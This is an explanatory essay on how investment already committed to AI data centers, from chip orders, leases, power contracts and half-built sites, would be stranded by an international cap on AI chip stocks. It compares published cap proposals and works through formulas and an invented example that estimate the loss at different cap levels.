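# Stranded data-center investment as an obstacle to capping AI chip stocks

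## What a chip cap and a stranded investment are

Governments that wanted to slow AI development could agree to a *stock cap*, a limit on the total computing power of the AI chips in a country or in the world. Companies have already committed large sums to chips, buildings and electricity that a strict cap would leave unused. A *stranded investment* is money spent on an asset that loses its value earlier than its owner expected, and those who stand to lose that money have a reason to oppose the cap. The sums are large enough to matter politically. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put that year's spending on computing clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

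Suppose a *neocloud*, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out (CoreWeave is one), is building a data center for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the site's chips would cost about $3.1 billion. The neocloud has spent $1.5 billion on the halls and the substation and has put down a $600 million deposit on the chips. It has also signed a *take-or-pay contract* for electricity, under which it pays a minimum every year whether or not it draws the power. The roof is on but the racks are still empty when the United States and China agree to freeze the world's chips at the number then running. From that day nobody may install the chips, and the neocloud is left with an empty data center, a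 debt and a power bill.

### Chips, units and limits

The chips in question are *accelerators*, processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. No sharp line separates them from other advanced chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers graphics processors, several more specialized chips, and even hardware not designed for AI that an owner could repurpose. It leaves the exact wording of the definition to an annex and works around the imprecise definition by measuring the computing capacity of a whole cluster.

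Chips differ so much in speed that a cap on their number would mean little. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing power of one H100. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses it to add up the world's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To allow for chips that work in other formats, they multiply the operations per second (in trillions) by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 that gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, so a chip that scores 31,648 counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which also matters in training, though they consider it less important than speed.

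A stock cap is one of several ways to restrict AI chips, and each affects a half-built data center differently. The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, plus the chips that owners installed, minus the chips they retired. A stock cap limits this total. A *limit on new additions* restricts how many chips owners install each year but doesn't affect those already running. A *use limit* restricts what people do with chips, for instance by forbidding training runs above a certain size, but doesn't limit the number of chips.

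Under a limit on additions, the neocloud may still get its chips if it wins a share of the year's allowance. Under a use limit, it can install all of them but could lose a tenant who wanted them for a forbidden training run. A stock cap at today's level is much harsher on a site under construction, because new chips can only replace retired ones, and few chips in a fast-growing stock are old enough to retire. Suppose the stock has doubled every year and a chip lasts five years. The chips that wear out in the first year of the cap were installed between four and five years earlier, and they make up about 3 percent of the total (1/16 minus 1/32). Owners who had planned to double the stock again could install only enough chips to replace that 3 percent.

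### What the main proposals would restrict

A US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, capped sales of AI chips to most countries, but it applied only to US exports. Three proposals for an international limit have drawn attention since late 2025. No state has agreed to any of them, and only parts of them resemble a stock cap.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can do it safely. Their November 2025 draft agreement centers on a use limit. Its parties would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval from inspectors. So that inspectors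 can check this, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. But if inspectors could not tell what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft's closest clause to a stock cap would let an executive council, at first just the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave enough for owners to replace aging chips and modestly expand approved uses. The council need not set a limit, and the draft gives no figure. If the council set one, the world's stock of chips would grow slowly or level off. Other clauses would affect how much owners could recover by selling unwanted chips. Sales within and between member countries would normally be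 allowed, sales to countries outside the agreement normally would not, and reselling parts from scrapped hardware would require express permission. Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a scenario presented as a recommendation and expressly not as a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the text, explains how. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side may audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, add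 that computing power may at most double each year, which is the part that matters most for investors. This limit works through a cap-and-trade system in which firms need permits for computing power. According to Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction the permits.

Plan A is therefore mainly a limit on growth, and the stock it permits could become enormous. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, reports worldwide ceilings that depend on the privacy of the service: 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services guaranteed to keep no record of what users write, 100 million for those where that guarantee is only probabilistic, and 100 billion for those with no guarantee. At the 2025 price of an H100, 100 billion of them would cost about $3,000 trillion, so no one building a data center today would reach that ceiling. The yearly doubling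 limit would strand the neocloud's site only if the industry was on course to grow faster. Chips in consumer devices start outside the permit system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production approached twice its current level, the plan would consider requiring permits for these chips or redesigning them to be useless for AI training.

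Some of the plan's sympathizers want much tighter limits. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred a variant that lets algorithms research continue but heavily restricts computing power, whereas Plan A would build a great many data centers. The scenario also sketches a complete shutdown, "Plan S". According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors sympathize with Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Both alternatives would strand far more investment than Plan A, so an estimate of the losses from "a deal with China" is of little use unless it specifies the deal.

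Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, published the shortest of the three proposals, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on his blog *Continuations* in August 2026. He wants the United States and China to negotiate limits on how many gigawatts of additional data centers they build, and would let other nations, which are far behind, build more. Inspectors would look for sites of a gigawatt and above, which are visible from space, and would keep accounts of processors and memory. Wenger expects the stock market to fall. He gives no figure for the limit and doesn't specify whether a site under construction counts as additional, which is the question that matters most to the neocloud.

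A limit in gigawatts, such as Wenger's, also works differently from a cap in H100-equivalents. An owner can raise a site's computing power without drawing more electricity by replacing old chips with ones that do more calculations per watt. Wenger's limit would therefore restrict new buildings and grid connections but leave the yearly trade in replacement chips largely alone. A stock cap in H100-equivalents would count all of the new chips' computing power. Wenger calls his agreement coarse, but a coarse agreement may be enough for a delay of a few years.

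### What counts as stranded

The neocloud's site would have cost at least $4.6 billion to finish, $1.5 billion for the buildings and $3.1 billion for the chips. The site is part of *planned capacity*, which is everything companies have announced they will build by a given date. *Committed capacity* is the part of planned capacity that companies have already spent money on or cannot back out of without a penalty. Announcing a project costs little, so a government that treated every announcement as a commitment would badly overstate how much investment its cap destroys.

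Accountants separate sunk costs, which the owner has paid and cannot get back, from avoidable costs, which the owner can still decline to pay. The $1.5 billion already spent on the site and the deposit on the chips are sunk. The remaining $2.5 billion of the chip price is avoidable if the supplier lets the neocloud cancel, but effectively sunk if the order is firm. Suppose the supplier accepts the cancellation and keeps the deposit, and the neocloud pays $300 million to get out of the power contract. The neocloud's loss from the cap is then $2.4 billion. It can recover some of this as *salvage value*, what an asset is still worth in resale or in another use. If an operator of ordinary servers pays $700 million for the halls and the grid connection, the stranded investment falls to $1.7 billion.

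The neocloud might have suffered part of that loss even without a cap, for example if a glut of computing power had pushed rents down before the site opened. Economists would call this part a *counterfactual loss*, and any estimate of the cap's cost has to subtract it. In practice the amount is contentious, since the owner will insist that the business was about to do very well.

The owner will probably also mention lost profits. Suppose the neocloud's business plan included $2 billion of profit over the life of the chips, after all costs. Adding that to the stranded investment would raise the neocloud's claim from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, but nobody ever spent the $2 billion, so it should be left out of an estimate of how much capital the cap wastes. It does belong in an estimate of how angry the owners will be, because shareholders who believed the plan will see their shares fall and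 may lobby as hard over the lost profit as over the deposit.

How much investment a cap strands depends on where it is set. A cap above committed capacity but below planned capacity strands nothing, though some planned projects can't go ahead. A cap below committed capacity catches half-built sites like the neocloud's, and one below installed capacity forces owners to switch off chips that are earning money. Governments can soften a low cap by *grandfathering*, which means exempting whatever existed or was under way before the rule, but each exempted site adds to the stock they meant to limit.

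A cap also makes some owners richer. When computing power becomes scarce, its price rises, and whoever holds permitted chips collects the difference, called a *scarcity rent*. A large cloud company could lose one unfinished site and earn more than before on ten finished ones. The neocloud has everything in one site, so it has no other sites to offset the loss.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1990s, American regulators spoke of "stranded costs" when competition left electric utilities with power plants that could no longer earn back what they had cost. *Unburnable Carbon*, a 2011 report from the London think tank Carbon Tracker, brought the idea into climate policy. According to the report, the world could emit about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and still have an 80 percent chance of holding global warming below 2 degrees. Burning all the proven reserves of coal,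 oil and gas would emit about 2,795 billion tonnes, so about four-fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground. Stock markets valued the companies as though they would sell all of their reserves.

The most widely used definition of stranded assets comes from a 2013 report on agriculture by Ben Caldecott, Nicholas Howarth and Patrick McSharry at the University of Oxford. It defines them as assets that have suffered unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations or conversion to liabilities. The neocloud has an example of each: a hall that its accountants must write down, a claim on chips that it can sell only at a discount, and a power contract that now only costs money. Because the loss must be unanticipated or premature, an accelerator that loses its value over the usual few years is not stranded.

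Fossil-fuel reserves and accelerators differ in a way that affects how far the climate evidence applies to chips. Much of an oil field's value is the profit its owner expects to earn on oil that was cheap to find, so a carbon limit wipes out a good deal of expected profit as well as invested capital. The buyer of an accelerator has paid the full price up front, mostly to its maker, and has only a few years to earn it back.

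Carbon Tracker began its comparison by counting what companies already held. Whoever sets a chip cap also has to start by counting the capacity that owners can no longer cancel. Only then can they calculate the loss at a given cap and trace it to shareholders, lenders, utilities and governments. Climate policy offers the longest record of how hard those losers could fight, and the export rules that have already stranded AI hardware offer the closest parallel. The cap's level, starting date, exemptions and any compensation depend on the existing capacity, the losses and the strength of the opposition, so a government that picks the level first will probably have to change it.

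## Counting the capacity already committed

A stock cap limits computing power, but companies report commitments in dollars and developers describe sites in megawatts, so whoever sets the cap has to convert both into chips. Two published figures allow a rough conversion. Nscale, a London neocloud, plans to fill a 200-megawatt building for Microsoft in Portugal with more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, or about 330 per megawatt, according to Barchart's *Microsoft’s Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4*. The head of Nebius, another neocloud, said in September 2026 that building 5 gigawatts would take about $250 billion of financing, according to Hindustan Times's *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. At these rates, a gigawatt would cost about $50 billion and hold some 330,000 chips, each with the computing power of several H100s.

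Even the megawatt figures need checking. The developer Crusoe describes its new campus for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas, as 900 megawatts, but the two buildings there will supply 672 megawatts to computers. An analyst who used the larger figure would overstate the number of chips by about a third.

The commitments come in six layers: chips already installed, chips on order, buildings under construction, electricity supply, leases that have not begun, and the AI labs' contracts for computing power. For each layer, the person setting the cap needs a current figure, the usual delay before the capacity arrives, and an estimate of what it costs to back out. Because the same site often appears in more than one layer, their sum is far larger than the investment at risk.

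### Chips installed and on order

Few companies publish how many accelerators they have running, so an estimate of the installed stock starts from sales. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. An analyst would total several years of such sales, add the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, and subtract retired chips.

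The result will be somewhat too high, because some chips are in storage waiting for a building with power. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than working sites to put them in. Negotiators need to choose whether a cap covers all chips held, including those in storage, or only those running. Installed chips have no lead time and nobody can cancel them, so the owner can only sell them or switch them off.

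Orders are harder to measure because the big buyers disclose purchase commitments as a lump sum that mixes chips with many other goods and services. Nvidia's orders to its suppliers are a better guide to timing. They totaled $390 billion at the end of October, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Nvidia expects to take delivery of $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and $118 billion after that. A cap announced in late 2026 would affect parts already ordered for 2029.

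Nvidia probably could not cancel these orders cheaply. Most of the latest increase comes from multiyear agreements for memory, which suppliers sign to guarantee sales. Memory for AI systems is almost fully booked for 2027 and 2028, according to a Moody's forecast reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. A supplier could easily find another customer now, but not under a worldwide cap, because every AI customer would be cutting orders at once. Nvidia's customers also seem to have firm orders, since Nvidia has honored the prices on existing purchase orders even though its own costs have risen.

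The $390 billion is what Nvidia pays for parts and factory capacity, and its customers pay much more for the finished product. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent next fiscal year, so the direct cost of a product would be a little over a quarter of its price. If all $390 billion went into products sold at that margin, customers would pay about $1.4 trillion for them. This estimate is crude because Nvidia may not use everything it has reserved, but it shows how much the value of Nvidia's orders from suppliers can differ from the value of customers' orders for the same chips.

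### Buildings and electricity

Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend more than $800 billion on capital investment in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027. These sums include chips as well as buildings, and they change with the accounting. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending for the calendar year from $190 billion to $175 billion, as CNA reported in *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Its plans had not changed, but it had decided to spread long leases over 25 years instead of 15, which reduces the annual figure.

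A data center typically takes a few years to build. Moody's estimated in February 2026 that the largest companies would not take control of some of their leased data centers for two or three years. Until a site is finished, its owner can stop work and save whatever it has not yet spent, apart from the penalties it owes to contractors. The money for the first half of a building is spent long before the money for the chips, so a cap imposed early in construction strands much less investment than one imposed at the end.

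Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing it. The same Moody's forecast puts the wait for a grid connection at years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Microsoft dropped out of an Nscale project at Loughton, England, after the expected connection date slipped from the end of 2026 to the 2030s, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Microsoft had announced its part in the project a month earlier. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply the Project Jupiter site, and Oracle gave notice that events outside its control might delay or cancel the project.

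Companies don't report power contracts in a form that analysts can simply add up. Meta puts energy infrastructure in the same footnote as its data-center leases, and the Federal Reserve combines energy contracts with several other obligations. The date a site is connected to power is more useful than the dollar amount of the contract, because the chips cannot run until then. The Moody's article *Power without delivery* warns lenders that a completed data center may still lack electricity. Such a site belongs in the inventory as sunk investment, but it does not yet add to the computing power in use.

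How easily an owner can get out of its commitments after a cap depends on what it has bought. It has to keep paying under a take-or-pay contract. Gas turbines are in short supply, so an owner that no longer needs one should be able to resell it, at least to a buyer that isn't also building a data center.

### Leases that have not begun

Large technology companies rent many of their data centers from developers and sign the leases years before the buildings are ready. Until the landlord hands over the building, US accounting rules keep the lease off the tenant's balance sheet, and the tenant discloses the future rent in a footnote. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), added up these footnotes for Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle as of the end of 2025. The five companies owed $969 billion in future lease payments,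 with $307 billion for leases already running and $662 billion for leases that had not begun. The $662 billion was more than all the debt that Moody's attributed to the five.

The companies had followed the rules. One of the analysts told Fortune that the companies had not yet received the buildings that would create the liability, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*. Press accounts of these figures need careful reading, though, because the same article describes the whole $969 billion as data centers "yet to be built", even though $307 billion of it is for leases already running.

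The $662 billion total overstates committed AI capacity in some respects. It adds up rents due over many years without discounting later payments. Oracle's leases, for example, came to $260 billion by mid-2026 and generally run for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly over 17 years and discounted at 6 percent a year, that rent is worth about $160 billion on the day the leases start. The total also includes Amazon's leases for warehouses, offices and aircraft, which have nothing to do with AI. And some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions that the parties have not yet met, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Reports Over $130 Billion In New Data Center Leases*.

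The count is too low in other respects. Companies leave out a renewal period unless they are reasonably certain to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 percent. Meta has signed leases on a campus that opens in 2029 for an initial four years at about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. The count includes that $12.3 billion but not the optional years or Meta's promise, under certain conditions, to make up the shortfall if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, which starts at about $28 billion.

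The count has nearly doubled since February. Reuters redid the count from mid-2026 filings in *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026), published by The Spokesman-Review. In *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, on the finance blog Second Order, Sean (2026) redid it from the filings available in late November. Moody's itself published a broader total in September that adds purchase commitments and guarantees, as 杨 reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. The rating agency KBRA (2026) and the Federal Reserve have each counted seven companies, the original five plus Nvidia and Broadcom. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* lists what the Fed included.

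| Count | Companies | What it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | 5 | Leases not begun | $662 billion |
| Reuters in The Spokesman-Review, August 2026 | 5 | Leases not begun | $1.09 trillion |
| Sean, November 2026 | 5 | Leases not begun | $1.30 trillion |
| Moody's, as reported by 杨, September 2026 | 5 | Leases not begun (over $1 trillion), purchase commitments ($1.57 trillion), guarantees ($137 billion) | $2.8 trillion |
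| KBRA, August 2026 | 7 | Contractual commitments and maximum guarantees | $3.2 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, as reported by UA.News, November 2026 | 7 | Leases not begun, guaranteed payments, resale-value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |

These totals cover largely the same contracts, so adding them together would count many commitments more than once. Morgan Stanley's figures in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) match the Moody's total of $2.8 trillion, but they include purchases by Nvidia and Broadcom, which Moody's leaves out.

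Leases have the longest lead times in the inventory. Microsoft's begin between its fiscal years 2027 and 2034, Meta's between late 2026 and 2036, and Oracle's by fiscal 2029. A tenant usually can't cancel during the initial term unless the landlord delivers late. The amounts go out of date quickly. The total rose by more than $200 billion between the August and November counts, and Alphabet's share grew by half in a single quarter. If governments agreed to exempt everything companies had signed by a certain date, moving that date by three months could change the exemption by hundreds of billions of dollars.

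### One OpenAI contract, six entries

The last layer of committed capacity is the contracts through which AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has contracts that could bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI. It has not yet completed a data center and needs $174 billion of capital to meet its commitments, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses financing or delivery deadlines. Rzeczpospolita describes such exit clauses as the labs' protection when they deal with inexperienced builders. It says the labs hire such builders because they fear a shortage of computing power more than a failed project.

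Counting SB Energy's $430 billion as investment would give a figure about two and a half times the capital required, because OpenAI's payments have to cover not only the buildings and chips but also electricity, interest, staff and profit over many years.

Suppose OpenAI agrees to pay a cloud company $120 billion over the life of a one-gigawatt site. The cloud company records this in its *backlog*, the total of signed sales it has yet to deliver. It rents the building from a developer for $30 billion and orders $35 billion of chips and servers. The developer spends $15 billion on construction. Nvidia orders $10 billion of memory and other parts for the chips. It also guarantees $12 billion of the rent to help the developer borrow. These numbers are invented, but they fit the rate of $50 billion per gigawatt.

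| Entry | Where it appears | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments | Cloud company's backlog | $120 billion | Drop: they pay for the use of the site |
| Rent | Cloud company's lease footnote | $30 billion | Drop: it repays the construction cost |
| Chips and servers | Cloud company's purchase commitments | $35 billion | Keep |
| Construction | Developer's accounts | $15 billion | Keep |
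| Memory and parts | Nvidia's supply commitments | $10 billion | Drop: the chip price includes them |
| Guarantee | Nvidia's guarantees | $12 billion | Drop: Nvidia pays only if the tenant doesn't |

The six entries total $222 billion, but the site costs $50 billion. The analyst should count only the entries for spending on physical things and leave out transfers between the companies involved.

Many developers are private and publish no construction costs, so for their buildings the analyst replaces the construction entry with the discounted value of the tenant's lease. Nvidia also orders parts for chips that no customer has ordered yet. Those parts are a real commitment that no customer order reflects, so they stay in the inventory at cost.

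The financial commitments to PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio, overlap in the same way. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion of credit support. The leases, the developer's expected income and Nvidia's guarantee all concern the same buildings. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, which equals the sum of its supply orders, its guarantees and $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds. That total apparently counts the Ohio guarantee as money Nvidia will spend. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives $518 billion from the same quarterly results.

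The Fed's total has this problem on a larger scale, because it combines companies that sell chips with companies that buy them. Nvidia's promise to buy memory and Microsoft's promise to buy the chips that contain it can both be in the sum. Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value" in a speech quoted by Richter (2026) in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*. That maximum is sensible for a bank regulator to measure, since each promise could fail separately, but it is a poor estimate of what a cap would strand.

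### Separating commitments from announcements

After removing duplicates, the analyst can sort the remaining capacity into four groups. *Installed* capacity is running or ready to run. Capacity *under construction* has workers on site and money already spent on building. *Contracted* capacity has a signed agreement with a penalty for leaving, but little or nothing has been built. Everything else is *announced*, including capacity under contracts that a party can leave without penalty. Committed capacity is the total of the first three groups.

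A single company can have capacity in all four categories. In August 2026 Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips running and planned to have almost 500,000, so about 95 percent of its intended fleet was not yet running. Part of that 95 percent is under construction, part is under contract to Anthropic on the conditions described above, and part may be only a plan. Nebius had raised around 20 percent of the $250 billion it needs for its 5 gigawatts. This suggests it has funded roughly one gigawatt, and the analyst should list the other four gigawatts as announced unless Nebius can produce firm orders or leases.

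The typical error is to treat announcements as commitments. Suppose a country has 20 gigawatts installed, 15 under construction, 10 under contract and 55 announced, and its government proposes a cap equal to 50 gigawatts. The first three categories are committed and total 45 gigawatts, so the cap strands nothing. Opponents who also count the announcements could say that it destroys half of a 100-gigawatt program, or $2.5 trillion of investment at $50 billion per gigawatt. The cap does prevent 50 gigawatts of announced projects, which is a loss to their promoters, but the money for those projects is unspent or was never raised.

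Much of what developers have announced would not get built even without a cap. Three estimates from 2026 support this, though they measure different things. In October, analysts at Bernstein judged about 35 percent of the planned US project pipeline to be credible, but projects they did not find credible may still get built in some form. Goldman Sachs estimated that only 50 percent of planned data-center capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week. The rest could include sites that open three years late. RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company, found at least 47 large US projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. It looked only at the largest projects and calls the number conservative. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count without the total number of projects, and the delayed projects may still go ahead.

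The discount applies mainly to the announced group, so it would be a mistake to average the three estimates or multiply the whole inventory by 35 percent. A half-finished building with a tenant and a power connection is much more likely to open than a project that has only been announced, and applying the same percentage to both would understate how much investment a low cap would strand. The estimates suggest that perhaps half or more of the 55 announced gigawatts in the example would have failed without any cap. First-time developers hold almost half of the US pipeline, more than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and lenders have become more cautious.

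The quickest way to detect the error is to look for the document behind a number. A real lease commitment appears in a company's filings with an amount, a starting period, a length and any conditions, the four items Sean advises investors to look for. A forecast has none of these. The $10 trillion in the *Hindustan Times* headline is an economist's projection of US spending from 2025 to 2032. *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that S&P expects six companies to invest more than $7 trillion in AI and data centers between 2025 and 2030. Nobody owes either sum, because some of the money is already spent and much of the rest is for projects that companies can still decline to start.

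For an individual site, the analyst can check whether lenders have advanced the money, the utility has given a connection date, and construction is visible. Moody's recommends using satellite images to compare a developer's announced schedule with its progress. A site that passes none of these tests is only an announcement, even if its sponsor is famous. The $500 billion Stargate program, which OpenAI launched with President Trump's support, includes sites under construction but has also had permits refused and faced delays, so its headline figure should not go into the inventory as a single entry.

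### The missing Chinese half

The totals above come from filings with US regulators and include no Chinese companies. Nvidia's order book doesn't fill the gap, because its revenue forecast excludes data-center computing sales to China and its supply orders don't cover the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make for their home market. Chinese negotiators can reconstruct much of the American pipeline from public documents, but American negotiators have no inventory of similar quality for China.

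A cap at the same level in both countries could strand a great deal of investment in one and none in the other, and without a count of committed capacity, neither government could check the other's complaints about losses. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have owners place all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities. That would reveal the chips already installed, but to count all committed capacity, the two governments would also have to exchange records of orders, leases and half-built sites before they agreed on a cap.

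## Calculating the loss at a given cap

Once an analyst has an inventory of committed capacity, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate the investment that a cap would strand. They work out how many planned chips the cap would exclude each year and how much of the cost of those chips the owners can no longer avoid, then subtract what the owners could recover and what they would have lost even without the cap.

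### The formulas

With S for the stock, R for retirements and A for additions, the stock changes in year t as follows:

S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> − R<sub>t</sub> + A<sub>t</sub>

If C is the cap, the most that owners may add in year t is

C − S<sub>t−1</sub> + R<sub>t</sub>

When the stock has already reached the cap, C equals S<sub>t−1</sub>, and owners may add exactly R<sub>t</sub>, as replacements. If they had planned to add P<sub>t</sub>, the cap blocks

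B<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t</sub> − (C − S<sub>t−1</sub> + R<sub>t</sub>)

or nothing, if the result is negative. The loss in money is then

Loss = Σ (B<sub>t</sub> × k × f<sub>t</sub>) − V

Here k is the cost of a unit of computing power, including its share of the building and the power supply. V is the salvage value of everything blocked. The sunk share, f<sub>t</sub>, is the part of the cost that owners have already paid or can no longer avoid paying when governments announce the cap, including any cancellation penalties.

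The formula covers only blocked additions. If governments set the cap so low that owners have to switch off working chips, the loss also includes the remaining value of those chips.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, and owners retire 2 million each year. They plan to add 4 million in year 1, 6 million in year 2 and 8 million in year 3, which would raise the stock to 12, then 16, then 22 million. Each million H100-equivalents costs $45 billion. When the government announces its cap, owners have sunk 80 percent of the cost of the year-1 additions, 40 percent for year 2 and 10 percent for year 3.

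The price is at least realistic. A million H100s cost about $31 billion in 2025. Manzi, Georges and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, give a rule of thumb of three dollars of equipment for every dollar spent on a data-center building. That would bring the total for chips and building to a little over $41 billion.

Suppose the cap is 10 million. In year 1, owners can replace the 2 million chips they retire, so the cap blocks the other 2 million of the 4 million they had planned. It blocks 4 million in year 2 and 6 million in year 3. The loss before salvage is

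$45 billion × (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.1) = $171 billion

A cap of 12 million allows all of the year-1 additions, and a cap of 16 million also allows the year-2 additions.

| Cap (millions) | Blocked, year 1 | Blocked, year 2 | Blocked, year 3 | Stranded before salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | $171 billion |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 | $99 billion |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $27 billion |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

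At a cap of 10 million, the blocked projects would have cost $540 billion to complete. Owners have not spent $369 billion of that and can still use it for something else, so the $540 billion figure, which opponents of the cap may well quote, overstates the loss.

Raising a low cap reduces the loss much more than raising a high one. Between 10 and 12 million, each extra million reduces the loss by $36 billion, because it makes room for projects that are nearly finished. The reduction per extra million falls to $18 billion between 12 and 16 million, and to $4.5 billion between 16 and 22 million.

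The loss also depends on who gets the allowance for replacements. The calculation above gives each year's allowance to projects planned for that year. Suppose the government instead gives it to the projects with the most money sunk in them. In year 2, owners then install the 2 million chips left over from year 1, and in year 3 they install 2 million of the year-2 chips. The stock still never exceeds 10 million, but the cap now blocks projects for 4 million of the year-2 chips and all 8 million of the year-3 chips, and the loss falls from $171 billion to $108 billion. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, since owners pay interest on a site while it stands idle.

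Owners would retire 2 million of 10 million chips each year if chips lasted five years and the stock contained equal numbers of every age. The real stock is much younger. If it had doubled every year until the cap, owners would retire only about 0.3 million chips in year 1, 0.6 million in year 2 and 1.3 million in year 3. This would leave less room for replacements and raise the loss at a cap of 10 million to about $260 billion.

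### How long a chip lasts

Investors and companies disagree about how long accelerators last. According to an October 2026 column in Bloomberg Opinion, companies *depreciate* them, or spread their cost in the accounts, over three to six years. A $30,000 chip reduces yearly profit by $10,000 on a three-year schedule but by only $5,000 on a six-year one, so a company that assumes a longer life looks more profitable at first.

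Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming their equipment would last too long, since Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years. The companies don't agree on how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

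The dispute matters most for neoclouds, because their debts stay fixed while their chips lose value. If the chips become outdated too soon, a neocloud has to write them down and may have little left for shareholders after repaying its lenders. CNA reported in *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* that some investors fear chips will be obsolete before the data centers meant for them open.

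Recent prices support a longer useful life for chips. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25 percent in July 2026 and by another 10 percent later that quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). It could hardly have done that if its older chips were becoming worthless. But a shortage can keep old chips in use only while it lasts, so a year of rising prices is weak evidence of what today's chips will earn in 2030.

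The next table varies the chip life in the example. It keeps planned additions the same and assumes an evenly aged stock, so owners retire 3.3 million chips a year if chips last three years and 1.7 million if they last six.

| Cap (millions) | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $93 billion | $171 billion | $191 billion |
| 12 | $45 billion | $99 billion | $119 billion |
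| 16 | $9 billion | $27 billion | $41 billion |

A short chip life reduces the loss because every retired chip makes room under the cap for a planned one. This holds only if companies would order the same number of chips however long the chips last. Companies whose chips wear out quickly might order more to reach the same stocks of 12, 16 and 22 million. The extra orders would then offset the extra retirements, and the loss at a cap of 10 million would be $171 billion whatever the chip life.

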